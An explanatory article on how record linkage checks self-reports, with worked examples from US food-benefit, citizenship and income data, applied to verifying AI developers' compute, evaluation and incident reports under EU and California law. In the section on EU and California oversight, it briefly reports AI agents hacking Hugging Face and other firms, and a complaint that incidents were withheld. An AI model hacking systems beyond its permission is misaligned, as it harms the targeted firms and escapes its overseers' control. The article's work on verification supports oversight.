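# Checking AI developers' self-reported compute and safety figures by record linkage, as statistical agencies check survey answers

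## How linked records check a self-reported answer

Record linkage means finding the entries in two files that describe the same person, company or object. Statistical agencies use it, among other things, to check self-reports, the answers and figures that people and organisations supply about themselves. They compare each answer with an administrative record, which a government keeps to run a programme such as taxation or immigration rather than to produce statistics. In the United States, much of this work concerns income. According to the National Academies' *Data Linkage to Improve Income Measurement* (2023), one of the earliest large projects linked the Current Population Survey, a national household survey, to the files of the tax and social security authorities.

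Developers, the companies that train AI models, also report on themselves, stating how much computation a model took to train, how it performed in safety tests and how they have released it. Some of these figures now determine a company's legal duties, but no neutral body keeps comparable records of them. Whether the statistical agencies' method could test these figures depends on what the method requires, which one person's survey answer is enough to show.

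### One answer and one record

An interviewer asks a woman whether she received food benefits last year, and she says no. An analyst then looks her up in the state agency's file of everyone it paid through the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food-aid scheme, and finds twelve monthly payments.

A single mismatch between a woman's survey answer and SNAP records doesn't show why the two differ. She may have forgotten the benefit or preferred not to report it, or the analyst may have found another woman with the same name. The lookup is more useful when repeated for everyone in the survey. Shantz and Fox, whose work the National Academies review, did this with SNAP files from seven states and survey answers from 2009 to 2015. They found that more than 40 percent of recipients had not reported the benefit. Other researchers had already compared survey totals with what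 the agencies paid and found that surveys undercount SNAP money. Linking each person's answer to their record also shows who left the money out, and it reveals errors in opposite directions, which cancel in a total.

### What the check needs

The analyst first needs a record whose content comes from someone other than the person who gave the answer. Wages in the United States meet this condition fairly well, because the employer files the form that states them. A self-employed plumber, however, both writes the tax return and answers the survey. If the plumber leaves cash jobs out of both, the two sources agree and both are wrong. The National Academies judge that self-employment income is probably too low in both surveys and tax records. The plumber's tax return is therefore an administrative record but not an independent one, and the same is true of any figure that a company files with a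 regulator about itself.

The two files must also share an identifier, called a linkage key. This can be a Social Security number or a Protected Identification Key, a code that the Census Bureau's matching system assigns to people for linking records.

Both sources must also use the same definition and cover the same period. Tax records describe tax-filing units, while surveys describe households, and the two do not always match. Married couples who live together can file separately, and a child of divorced parents can appear on the return of the parent the child does not live with. Household income can therefore differ from the income on one return even if everybody told the truth.

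What a missing record means depends on whom the file covers. A state's SNAP file lists every participant in that state, so a person who isn't in it almost certainly received no SNAP benefits there. US tax files include only people for whom someone filed a return or an income form, so they leave out many people with low incomes. A person missing from those files may have had no income, or may have had some income but no duty to file.

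The last requirement, and the one projects neglect most, is a known rate of linkage error. A false match joins entries for different people, while a missed match leaves two entries for the same person unlinked. Missed matches do harm mainly because they are not random. When Hokayem, Bollinger and Ziliak tried to link survey respondents to social security earnings records, the respondents they could link were on average 14 years younger than those they could not, and much less likely to be poor or to have dropped out of high school. An analyst who drops the unlinked people therefore measures the honesty and memory of a younger and better-off group than the survey sampled. Many studies give extra weight to linked people who resemble the unlinked ones, which works only if they also answer similarly.

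### Matching without a common number

When both files share an identifying number, linking them is close to a lookup. But many files have only names, birth dates and addresses, and these contain misspellings, nicknames and old surnames. The standard method for linking such files goes back to Howard Newcombe in 1959, and Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter formalized it mathematically ten years later. The Census Bureau statistician Winkler sets out the model in *Machine Learning and Record Linkage*.

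Record linkage compares an entry from one file with an entry from another to judge whether they describe the same person (a true pair) or different people (a false pair). For each field, m is the chance that the entries agree if the pair is true, and u is the chance that they agree if it is false. Typing errors, marriages and house moves keep m below 1, while u depends mostly on how common the value is. Agreement on a field multiplies the odds that the pair is true by m/u, and disagreement multiplies them by (1 − m)/(1 − u). The pair's score adds up the base-2 logarithms of these factors, so an agreement adds log₂(m/u) points, and each point doubles the odds.

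Suppose a survey has 1,000 respondents, all of whom appear in a register of one million people. The m and u values below are invented but plausible.

| Field | m | u | Points if the entries agree | Points if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname, uncommon | 0.95 | 0.001 | +9.89 | −4.32 |
| Surname, common | 0.95 | 0.01 | +6.57 | −4.31 |
| Birth date | 0.97 | 0.00004 | +14.57 | −5.06 |
| Sex | 0.98 | 0.5 | +0.97 | −4.64 |

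A respondent and a register entry that agree on an uncommon surname, birth date and sex score 9.89 + 14.57 + 0.97 = 25.43 points. Only one of the million entries is the right one, so the starting odds are 1 to 999,999, or −19.93 points. Adding the two scores gives 5.50 points, which means odds of about 45 to 1 and a probability near 98 percent. With a common surname, the same three agreements give odds of only 4.5 to 1, or about 82 percent, so nearly one such link in five would be false.

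Suppose the respondent has married and changed her surname since the register last recorded it. Her birth date and sex still agree, but the score drops to 11.22 and the odds to about 1 in 420, because some twenty other people in a register of a million share her birth date and sex. The computer will reject her true entry, so she becomes a missed match.

Fellegi and Sunter use two cut-offs. The computer accepts pairs above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one and sends the rest to a clerk. They proved that, for any chosen limits on false and missed matches, this rule leaves the fewest pairs for clerks to review. The proof assumes that m and u are correct. Adding up the points also assumes that agreement on one field is independent of agreement on another, both among true pairs and among false pairs. Twins break that assumption because they share a birth date, usually a surname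 and often a sex, so two different people can score the full 25.43.

Analysts don't know in advance which pairs are true, so they have to estimate m and u from the files themselves. With three fields that either agree or disagree, a pair can show eight patterns. The shares of pairs showing each pattern add up to one, so they give seven independent equations. There are seven unknowns: three values of m, three of u and the share of pairs that are true. With more fields, analysts guess which pairs are true, estimate m and u from that guess, use the estimates to improve the guess, and repeat.

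For the 1990 census, the Census Bureau ran this procedure separately in 457 regions, because the best values differ even between a city and its suburbs. Extensive field checks put the false-match rate at 0.2 percent. In one week, the number of pairs sent to clerks jumped in three regions because two typists had bypassed the program's checks on year of birth. Winkler writes that very few projects estimate their error rates at all. He adds that one of the main techniques for doing so without known true pairs typically fails on lists of businesses, where the scores of true and false pairs overlap.

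The larger the gap between records and survey answers, the more linkage error a check can tolerate. If 2 percent of links are false, about 2 in every 100 people with a SNAP record will be paired with a stranger's answer, which will usually be no. Those false links hardly matter when the gap is 40 percent, but they would obscure a gap of 1 percent.

### Reading a disagreement

A yes-or-no question gives four possible results for each linked pair. Abraham and colleagues compared survey answers about self-employment with tax records for the same Americans from 1996 to 2015, and two of their percentages, which the National Academies quote, are enough to fill three of the four cells. Of the people who reported self-employment income in the survey, 51.5 percent had none on their tax returns. Of the people with such income on their returns, 66.7 percent did not report it in the survey. Scaled to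 100 people who said yes in the survey, that gives:

| | Record: yes | Record: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer: yes** | 48.5 | 51.5 |
| **Answer: no** | about 97 | unknown |

The discrepancy rate, the share of linked entries on which the two sources disagree, is hard to interpret without the table behind it, because it depends heavily on whether people with no self-employment income in either source are counted. Among people with self-employment income in at least one source, the rate is about 75 percent. If nine people in ten had none in either source, the same errors would give a rate of 7.5 percent for everybody.

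The table shows that an answer and a record disagree, but not why. The answer may be false, as it probably is for most of the SNAP recipients who did not report their benefits. The record may be wrong or out of date. For example, a person who truthfully tells an interviewer about cash work but never reports it to the tax authority falls in the upper right cell. A false match may have paired one person's answer with another person's record, though both told the truth. Or the sources may define the item differently. Eggleston, Klee and Munk found that 32 percent of respondents in another US survey who reported only unincorporated self-employment had no matching tax form. Some may have hidden the income. Others may have earned less than $400, below which the law requires no self-employment form, so both the answer and the record would be correct.

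A missed match can also look like a disagreement. If an analyst misses a respondent's record in a benefit file and enters "no record", the linkage failure will look like evidence that the person received no benefits. For all these reasons, agencies cannot automatically accept the record over the answer. The National Academies call it "a big assumption" that administrative records are free, or nearly free, from error.

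### What AI developers report, and to whom

Developers report figures on training compute, evaluations and deployment. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Deployment means making a model available for use, inside or outside the company. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) points out that even for training compute, which looks like a plain count, no common standard settles which activities to include.

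The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require such reports from the largest developers. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models and may pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). It applies above 10^26 operations, and later fine-tuning counts towards that total, according to the compliance firm Secure Privacy. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have heavier duties under SB 53. The table lists what each law requires of the developers with the heaviest duties, based on the European Commission's *General FAQ* and the Californian text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* and on the legal site CounselStack.

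| Figure | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Notice within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of knowing that the model will; documentation of computing resources and energy use on request | Not among the items a transparency report must contain |
| Evaluations | Model evaluations, including documented adversarial testing | Published summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played; summaries on internal use to the state, normally every three months |
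| Deployment | Reports of serious incidents without undue delay | Published release date, intended uses and restrictions; reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days |

Under both regimes, the developer writes its own entry. The European Commission learns that a model has crossed the threshold mainly from the company that trained it, although the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Like the plumber's tax return, these filings are administrative records but not independent ones. Comparing a developer's published compute figure with the one in its notice to the Commission would catch carelessness or inconsistent reporting, but not a false figure repeated in both places.

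The European Commission can obtain better evidence than developers' own answers. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the powers it has had since 2 August 2026: it can demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also commission independent evaluations with access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A test result from such an outside evaluator would be an independent record. In the year before these powers began, the Commission relied on information from providers and technical talks with them. The first serious use of the powers may be close. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December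 that formal investigations of the two developers could open that month, over AI agents that had hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and three other firms. The evidence the Commission had at that point was the companies' own replies.

California relies more on punishment than on inspection. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) preserves an earlier draft that would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement.

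The law also keeps incident reports from researchers by exempting them from the state's public records act. The yearly summary that begins in 2027 will contain only anonymised totals, so it will lack the key that a linkage study needs to tie each entry to a company and a model. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' hacks, and *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that the company withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company". The state is alleging what record linkage calls a coverage error, which is hard to detect because a file that omits a company's incidents looks the same as the file of a company that had none.

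Elsewhere, the developer or user of an AI system is usually the one who tests it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers laws, guidance, strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026 in twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union but not the United States or China. It identifies 136 provisions on evaluating AI systems or verifying claims about them, six of which are binding law. Ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, with some counted in both groups because they offer a choice.

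These are counts of provisions, so a country with one long guidance document can weigh more than a country with one strict statute, and the researchers did not observe what companies do in practice. For someone checking a developer's figures, what the provisions say may matter more than the count of ninety. Most provisions that call for a test name the type of test but specify neither a benchmark nor a failing result. An outside evaluator who repeated a developer's test under such a rule could get a different number and have no agreed standard for judging either number wrong.

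## Citizenship answers and immigration status records in the United States

The US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey asks whether each person in a household is a citizen. One member usually answers for everyone, and nobody has to show proof of citizenship. Noncitizens may have reason to hide their status, even though federal law bars the use of census data for immigration enforcement.

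A state's food-benefit file shows conclusively whether the state paid someone. Citizenship is harder to check because immigrants can naturalise, and the agency that keeps the record may learn of it years later or never.

### What totals could show

The first checks compared totals without linking individuals. In 1997, Passel and Clark compared the number of naturalised citizens in the 1990 census and a 1996 survey with the immigration service's figures, according to *How well does the American Community Survey count naturalized citizens?* (Van Hook and Bachmeier, 2013). They concluded that about 75 percent of the people reported as naturalised who had lived in the country for less than five years were probably not citizens. Among longer-settled immigrants from Mexico and Central America, the share was about a third. They presented the work at a conference but never published their method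 in detail.

Van Hook and Bachmeier repeated the exercise for 2010. They started from government records of 5.5 million naturalisations since 1990, counting only people who had arrived since 1990 and naturalised as adults. After subtracting an estimated 166,000 people who had died and 398,000 who had left the country, they had 4.93 million. The American Community Survey estimate for the same group was 5.26 million, 7 percent higher. For Mexican immigrants, it was 31 percent higher. Most immigrants need five years of permanent residence before they can naturalise, yet the survey data implied that there were 16,000 naturalised Mexican men who had lived in the country less than five years, compared with about 600 based on the naturalisation records.

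The overall excess depends on how many naturalised citizens have emigrated, and the United States has had no official emigration statistics since 1956. If none had left, the survey and the records would agree almost exactly. Van Hook and Bachmeier nevertheless advised researchers to accept citizenship answers from everyone except recent arrivals, Mexican men and older Mexican women.

### Linking each answer to a record

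In December 2017 the Department of Justice asked the Census Bureau to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. The request led bureau staff to test how good such answers are, and Brown, Heggeness and colleagues published the results in *Understanding the Quality of Alternative Citizenship Data Sources for the 2020 Census* (2018). They used the bureau's Protected Identification Key to link answers from the 2016 American Community Survey to the Numident, the Social Security Administration's file of applications for Social Security cards.

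In 1972, the agency began requiring applicants to provide evidence of citizenship, such as a passport or a birth record. The applicant therefore supplies the information for the entry, but a document issued by someone else supports it. This makes the entry more independent than the plumber's tax return or a developer's notice to the European Commission.

Of the people recorded as citizens, 99.6 percent answered that they were citizens. The two sources agree slightly less often on whether a person is male or female: in the 2010 census, the figure was 99.4 percent. Of the people recorded as noncitizens, however, 37.6 percent also answered that they were citizens. Weighted to the whole population, the linked answers work out roughly as follows, in millions of people:

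| | Record: citizen | Record: noncitizen |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer: citizen** | 249.3 | 7.6 |
| **Answer: noncitizen** | 1.0 | 12.6 |

The discrepancy rate for the whole table is only about 3 percent, because most people are citizens in both sources. But most of the disagreements involve people who answered that they were citizens and whose records list them as noncitizens, so the count of noncitizens is 13.6 million based on the answers and 20.2 million based on the records.

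Linking also changed which groups appeared most likely to give answers that conflict with their records. Hispanic people make up the largest group among the 7.6 million, at 2.6 million, which may be why comparisons of totals pointed to Mexican immigrants. But they are also the largest group of recorded noncitizens, and their discrepancy rate is the lowest of any ethnic group. Non-Hispanic white people have the highest. With education, years in the country and other characteristics held constant, the gap between the two groups is 16 percentage points. The comparison leaves out noncitizens who have no Social Security number, though, many of whom are Hispanic.

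### Why recorded noncitizens answer "citizen"

Some of the 7.6 million may have knowingly given a false answer. Brown and colleagues also considered whether the match was false, the record was wrong or outdated, or the person answering had guessed a lodger's status or misunderstood the question. They then looked for the pattern each cause would leave in the data.

Records that wrongly show noncitizens as citizens would put people in the lower left cell of the table. That cell holds only 0.4 percent of recorded citizens, so such errors must be rare, and they could not explain the upper right cell anyway.

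Among recorded noncitizens, Brown and colleagues found more disagreement between records and answers when the matching system had given the link a higher confidence score. The difference was 4.6 percentage points with other characteristics held constant. If false matches explained the disagreement, the less certain links should disagree most, because a noncitizen's record joined to a stranger's answer will usually produce a disagreement.

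The table is further evidence that false matches alone did not produce the 37.6 percent rate of "citizen" answers among recorded noncitizens. About 95 percent of linked people answer "citizen", so about 40 percent of noncitizens' links would have to be wrong to produce that rate. A recorded citizen falsely linked to a random person would show a "noncitizen" answer about 5 percent of the time. Even if false matches caused every disagreement among recorded citizens, only about 8 percent of their links could be wrong. Noncitizens' links may be wrong more often than citizens', but probably not five times as often.

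Out-of-date records are the most serious rival explanation. The Social Security Administration does not automatically learn that someone has naturalised; the new citizen has to apply for a new card and show proof. Brown and colleagues therefore compared the number of people whose Social Security record changed to "citizen" from 2010 to 2016 with the immigration service's count of naturalisations. The Social Security file recorded 288,000 fewer. That gap is much smaller than the 2.1 million people in the upper right cell who said they had naturalised in those years.

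This test is weaker than it looks because it, too, compares totals. Suppose one woman naturalised in 2004 but applied for her new card only in 2012, while another naturalised in 2012 and never applied. The first woman's late update offsets the second's missing one, so the totals agree. Late updates are common. Among people whom both sources showed as naturalised, a third gave a naturalisation year more than five years before their record changed. The file could therefore lack far more than 288,000 of the naturalisations from those years. The test also covers only a third of the people in the cell who said they had naturalised. Most of the others gave earlier years, for which the file falls further short of the official count.

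Late updates cannot explain every case, however. About 16 percent of the people in the cell, or 1.2 million, said they had been citizens from birth. If they were right, their records had been wrong since their first application, when they showed their documents.

Among recorded noncitizens, survey answers disagreed with the records most often for the person filling in the form and least often for nonrelatives, a difference of 5.5 percentage points after adjustment. Guessing should produce the opposite pattern, because people should guess most when they answer for lodgers and other nonrelatives and least when they answer for themselves. Recorded noncitizens were also less likely to be reported as citizens in households where the main respondent spoke no English than in English-speaking households, so misunderstanding does not fit either. Among recorded citizens, poor English did go with more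 wrong answers, as one would expect if some respondents misread the question.

Respondents left the citizenship question blank about one time in ten for unrelated people recorded as noncitizens, but rarely for themselves. They could plausibly claim not to know a lodger's status, but hardly their own. Brown and colleagues infer that some noncitizens protect others by skipping the question and protect themselves by answering "citizen". False claims of citizenship were less common when an interviewer asked the questions than when people filled in the form alone. The researchers suggest that people may find it harder to lie in person, or may come to trust the interviewer.

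The cleanest check uses holders of Individual Taxpayer Identification Numbers (ITINs), a small group whose true status is hardly in doubt. The tax authority issues ITINs to people who must file a tax return but cannot get a Social Security number, and only noncitizens may hold one. In the survey, 11.1 percent of ITIN holders appeared as citizens, and 6.6 percent as citizens from birth. Naturalisations missing from the Social Security file cannot explain those answers, though false matches could explain a few.

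### What the record misses

Some noncitizens do claim citizenship, but the 11.1 percent rate among ITIN holders is much lower than 37.6 percent. If all recorded noncitizens made false claims at the ITIN holders' rate, they would account for about 2.2 million of the 7.6 million disagreements. The true number could be higher, because the ITIN holders whom the bureau can link may be unusually candid. The number it linked in 2016 was only 35 percent of the number in 2010, either because fewer holders were in the survey or because more of them gave details that did not match their tax records.

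The earlier comparison of totals is another reason for caution. Of the people in the upper right cell, about 6.4 million said they had naturalised. If most of those claims were false, the survey should count far more naturalised citizens than the official records support, yet Van Hook and Bachmeier found an excess of only 4 to 10 percent, depending on the emigration rate. Their figures leave out people who arrived before 1990, so they are not conclusive, but they fit a mixture of false answers and out-of-date records better than false answers alone. Brown and colleagues likewise conclude that faults in both the survey and the records could contribute to the difference.

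Some citizens never appear in the official counts. Since 2000, a child under 18 has generally become a citizen automatically when a parent naturalises, and the immigration service learns of only some of these cases. Such a person can truthfully answer "citizen" for decades while their Social Security record still lists them as a noncitizen.

The file shows no status for many older people. When the researchers linked it to the 2010 census, 57.6 million people had a Social Security record with no citizenship entry, mostly because they had applied before the agency required evidence of citizenship. The researchers treated those born in the United States as citizens, which is nearly always right. After excluding people who had died or were over 100, and those whose status the agency had since filled in, they were left with about 2.5 million foreign-born people, whose status they recorded as unknown.

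The largest gap is people who have no number. The bureau could not assign a key to 9 percent of the people in the 2010 census. In the American Community Survey, the share without a usable citizenship record rose from 8.5 percent in 2010 to 10.9 percent in 2016. Most of these people had given enough personal details for a search, but no record closely matched them. Many are probably immigrants without legal status, who have the strongest reason to give a false answer. The 37.6 percent figure therefore mainly describes legal residents, and no comparable figure exists for people without a matching record.

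### Counting the population from 31 sources

To fill such gaps, the Census Bureau obtained immigration, passport and border records, as well as more benefit files. *Noncitizen Coverage and Its Effects on U.S. Population Statistics* (Brown, Heggeness and Murray-Close, 2023) used 31 sources to estimate how many people lived in the United States on 1 April 2020, the date of the census. For people with neither a Social Security number nor an ITIN, the bureau grouped records that appeared to describe the same person and gave each group a new key. The researchers removed people recorded as having died, left the country or been deported. They also removed anyone with more than twelve addresses in two years, since that usually means the computer has merged several people's records.

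They arrived at 341.6 million people, 10.2 million (3.0 percent) more than the census had counted. Nearly all of the excess over the bureau's surveys consists of noncitizens. The records showed at least 32.5 million noncitizens, compared with 21.5 million in the American Community Survey. The numbers of citizens were almost the same, at 308.7 million in the records and 308.6 million in the survey.

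The fuller records include passports and naturalisation certificates, so they also help to assess the earlier disagreement. The survey's total for naturalised citizens was between 1.7 and 3.6 million higher than the total in these records. In the older check, 6.4 million people said they had naturalised but were recorded as noncitizens. The first figure is a difference between totals and the second is a count of people whose answers and records disagreed, but the much smaller first figure suggests that the Social Security file had missed many real naturalisations.

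The census probably missed some of the extra noncitizens because their homes were not on its address list. It starts from that list and generally does not try to reach homes that are missing from it. Of the noncitizens in the administrative records, 19.8 percent lived at addresses that the researchers could not link to the list, compared with 5.7 percent of citizens. Earlier fieldwork had found many Mexican immigrants living in converted or hidden housing that was not on the list. The excess over the census was also largest, at 8.4 percent, in six Texas border counties with many *colonias*, settlements with irregular housing and addresses.

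The census may still have counted a person whose address does not link. The address may be on the list in a different form, so the match was missed. The person may have moved, or another household may have listed them. The census also contains 54.3 million entries with too little information for a key, and some of these surely describe people the researchers could not find. Conversely, some people in the administrative records may have left the country or died before April 2020, and others may appear twice under different keys.

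Brown and colleagues tried to allow for the 54.3 million entries without keys by assuming that each described someone in the administrative records of the same age group, sex and Hispanic origin in the same county. After they had assigned all of these entries, 6.4 million noncitizens remained whom the census had apparently missed. This estimate assumes that noncitizens and citizens in each group are equally likely to have an entry without a key. If noncitizens are less likely to give their details, more of them have such entries, and the true number missed is smaller than 6.4 million.

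Those 6.4 million also happen to make up 19.8 percent of the noncitizens whose county the records show. *Citizenship question effects on household survey response* (Brown and Heggeness, 2025) gives 19.8 percent as the share of noncitizens who were not in the census. That figure evidently comes from the 6.4 million and depends on the same assumption. It is not the share at unlinked addresses.

The researchers also checked whether the excess could come from people wrongly included in the records. The records contain fewer people over 65 than the census does, which suggests that they don't include many dead people. It is harder to rule out people who had left the country. Those on temporary visas are the most likely to have left, but they make up only 1.1 million of the 6.4 million. Another 3.6 million have no known legal status, and other research finds that most unauthorised immigrants have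 lived in the country for over ten years. But for 61 percent of the people without a known legal status, tax records are the only source, so nothing else confirms that they were still living in the country.

Despite these doubts, the comparison shows something another survey could miss. The Census Bureau normally checks its count by sending interviewers to a sample of homes, but people who avoid the census may avoid these interviewers too. Tax and visa files have different gaps, because people file returns and apply for visas for reasons unrelated to the census.

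### Testing the question itself

These comparisons don't measure how asking about citizenship affects a count. In 2018, Brown and colleagues tried to predict this effect from homes that received both the 2010 census and the American Community Survey. The survey asks about citizenship, but it was also longer, with 75 questions to the census's ten. Response rates were lower for the survey than for the census in every group of homes, and the drop was 11.9 percentage points larger in homes that might include a noncitizen than in homes where everyone was clearly a citizen. Differences in income, education and similar characteristics explained about half of this gap. The citizenship question may have caused the remaining 6.1 points, but so may anything else that makes households with possible noncitizens less willing to answer a long form.

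In the summer of 2019 the Census Bureau sent a trial census form to 480,000 addresses, with the citizenship question on a randomly chosen half of the forms. In the official report, Poehler and colleagues (2020) found that 51.5 percent of households responded to the form with the question and 52.0 percent to the form without it, a difference that chance could explain. They had few details about households that had not replied, so they compared neighbourhoods. Even where more than 49 percent of residents were Hispanic, the question lowered response by only 1.1 percentage points.

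Brown and Heggeness then linked each address to administrative records of the people living there, including those who had never replied. In households with at least one ITIN holder, whom they treat as probably undocumented, the response rate fell from 27.5 percent without the citizenship question to 24.4 percent with it. In households of only US-born non-Hispanic white people, it fell from 70.4 to 69.7 percent. Households with an ITIN holder are only 2.4 percent of the sample, so their three-point fall lowers the overall rate by less than a tenth of a point. They are also a minority in most neighbourhoods, so comparing neighbourhoods had not revealed the effect.

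The citizenship question also led people to leave out household members. The online form first asked how many people lived in the home and then asked about each of them, with the citizenship question at the end of the first person's section. A respondent who gave a count of five but described only four people had probably left someone out. Households with an ITIN holder left out an average of 0.12 people without the question and 0.24 with it. The average hardly changed in the households of US-born white people. Such omissions can do more lasting damage than a refusal, because the bureau sends interviewers to homes that do not respond but is unlikely to correct a form that looks complete.

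*Citizenship Question Effects on Household Survey Response* (Brown and Heggeness, 2024), an earlier version of the study, also compared each response with the number of people the records placed at the address. In households that included both an ITIN holder and someone with a Social Security number, responses to the form without the citizenship question listed 1.78 fewer people than the records did. Some of those people had probably moved, so the gap doesn't measure only omissions. But because the test was randomised, errors in the records should be the same for both forms, and any wider gap on the form with the question should be due to the question. The gap was wider on that form for households with an ITIN holder, although the evidence was weaker after the researchers adjusted for living conditions.

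These effects are far smaller than some surveys predicted. In 2019, Kissam and colleagues asked undocumented immigrants whether they would take part in the census, and the share who said they would was 55 percentage points lower if it included the citizenship question. People often don't do what they predict they will, but the experiment may also understate the effect. It lacked the publicity of a real census, and the government dropped its plan for the question while people were still returning the forms. The records also leave out people with neither a Social Security number nor an ITIN, who may be the most reluctant to answer.

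## Income answers and tax records

Income is an amount, not a yes-or-no matter like citizenship, so an answer and a record can both be partly right. The US Census Bureau takes official income and poverty figures from an annual supplement to the Current Population Survey, which asks people what they received in the previous calendar year. Some households never reply, many respondents skip the income questions, and others leave out a pension or a second job.

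Since 2023 the bureau has also published the National Experimental Well-Being Statistics, which use tax and benefit records to correct the survey. *National Experimental Wellbeing Statistics* (Bee, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes the first release, which covers income in 2018.

### Linking a household to its records

The survey that asked about 2018 went to about 95,000 addresses. A code for each address links it to tax and benefit records for the people who live there, even if none of them replied. For households that replied, Protected Identification Keys link each person to tax returns, employers' wage forms, and pension and Social Security payments.

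Jobs are harder to link than people. Employers report most jobs twice, once to the tax authority on a wage form called the W-2 and once to the state's unemployment insurance office. The W-2 data that the bureau receives leave out what workers pay towards health insurance before tax, which the unemployment insurance reports should include. To combine the two, the bureau matches on the worker's key and the employer's tax number, but some employers use different numbers for the two reports. Of 264 million jobs, 82 percent matched directly, and another 6 percent matched after the researchers worked out which numbers belonged to the same employer. Most of the rest had only a W-2, partly because state unemployment insurance doesn't cover federal employees, church staff and some other workers.

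### Nonresponse, missing income and misreporting

Bee and colleagues first correct for households that did not reply by changing how much each household that did reply counts. Suppose the records show low wages at 20 percent of all occupied homes in the sample, but at only 15 percent of those that replied. Each low-wage home that replied would count for more, so that the replies resemble the whole sample. The real procedure balances many characteristics at once. The researchers also drop households in which the bureau could not assign a key to everyone aged 15 or over, and give extra weight to the linked households so that they reproduce the answers of everyone who replied.

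The bureau next estimates missing income. Among people with earnings in the survey, it had to estimate pay from the main job for 46 percent. In the regular survey, the bureau bases such estimates on other survey answers. For the experimental figures, it also uses the person's own W-2 and other records. This step also fills gaps in the records. For example, only 36 states had supplied data on cash welfare for 2018, so the researchers estimated the payments in the other states.

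The researchers correct for misreporting last. For Social Security and most pension income, they replace the survey answer with the amount on record. For wages, they choose between the answer and the record, because neither is always better.

Correcting for nonresponse and missing answers generally lowers the income estimates, though most of these decreases are too small to rule out chance. Correcting for misreporting raises the estimates by more. Correcting only for nonresponse would therefore have moved the 2018 figures further from the combined estimate.

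With all three corrections, median household income was 6.3 percent higher than in the survey and the poverty rate was 1.1 percentage points lower. The changes were much larger among older people, who often leave pensions and retirement account withdrawals out of their answers. Median income rose by 27.3 percent for households headed by someone aged 65 or over, and poverty among people of that age fell by 3.3 percentage points, or about a third. Median income for households with younger heads did not change significantly, and neither did child poverty.

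A second release revised the estimates for the same year. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Updated Estimates from the National Experimental Well-Being Statistics Project* (2025), median income was 6.1 percent higher than the official figure, and the poverty rate was 10.3 percent instead of 11.8. The correction to poverty grew from 1.1 to 1.5 points without any new survey answers. *National Experimental Well-Being Statistics Technical Note on Methodological Changes for Version 2* (2025) explains that the researchers had added benefit records and changed their model for combining wage answers with wage records. Such choices add uncertainty that the margin of sampling error does not measure.

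The third release extended the figures to 2016–2021 and showed that the survey's bias varies by year and by group. For people aged 65 and over, the corrected poverty rate was 3.2 to 4 percentage points below the official rate every year, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases New Estimates From the National Experimental Well-Being Statistics Project* (2025). For children, the two rates did not differ significantly in 2019, but the corrected rate was 2.5 points lower in 2020. During the pandemic, unemployment benefits, which people often leave out of survey answers, grew greatly, while wages, which people report fairly well, fell. Nonresponse had also begun to rise faster among low-income households. The bias measured for children in 2019 therefore could not be used to correct the 2020 figures.

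### When the answer is better than the record

About 5 percent of adults report wages in the survey but have no W-2. Some work for cash, and others have employers who failed to file. The tax authority and the Social Security Administration both hold W-2 data, but Bee and colleagues report that switching from one agency's copy to the other's changes the estimated poverty rate by 0.4 percentage points.

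If only one source shows wages for a person, the researchers use that source. They assume that wages missing from the records are undeclared or that the records are faulty, and that the person left out any wages missing from the survey. This is reasonable for most people, but if the computer wrongly links a person with no job to a working stranger, the stranger's wages are counted as that person's income.

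If both sources show wages but the amounts differ, the researchers assume that survey answers are right on average for people in similar work, though individuals misremember. They treat the records as more precise but possibly too low for a whole group, and choose the source with the smaller overall error. Suppose car mechanics report average pay of $40,000, but their tax records average $31,000 because some customers pay cash. The records are then $9,000 too low on average. Suppose also that individual answers typically miss by $8,000 in either direction, while individual records typically vary by $2,000 around their average shortfall. In thousands of dollars, the mean squared error is 8² = 64 for the answers and 9² + 2² = 85 for the records, so the answers are better. If the records were only $6,000 too low, their error would be 6² + 2² = 40, and they would be better.

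Under this rule, Bee and colleagues used the survey answer for 21 percent of the workers to whom they applied it, and for 59 percent of those in construction. Low earners tend to report more than their records show and high earners less, a pattern called mean reversion. The researchers could not determine from the data how much of this pattern is survey error, so they had to assume an amount, and the shares depend on it. The overall share would have been 6 percent under the strongest mean reversion they tried and 31 percent under none.

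They mostly use the tax figure for self-employment income, even when the survey and the tax record both show some. A plumber who tells the interviewer about cash jobs but leaves them off the tax return would therefore still look poorer than they are.

The Comprehensive Income Dataset, a separate Census Bureau project, also combines survey answers with administrative records. *Linking Survey and Administrative Data to Measure Income, Inequality, and Mobility*, by Medalia, Meyer and colleagues, describes its design. Meyer and Wu (2024), in *Poverty in the United States*, applied it to 2016, using survey wages where tax records had plausibly missed some. In their data, the survey captures only 53 percent of the money paid out in food benefits and 55 percent of retirement income. After correction, their totals are 90 to 100 percent of those in the national accounts. This makes large omissions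 unlikely, though errors for individual families may cancel out in the totals.

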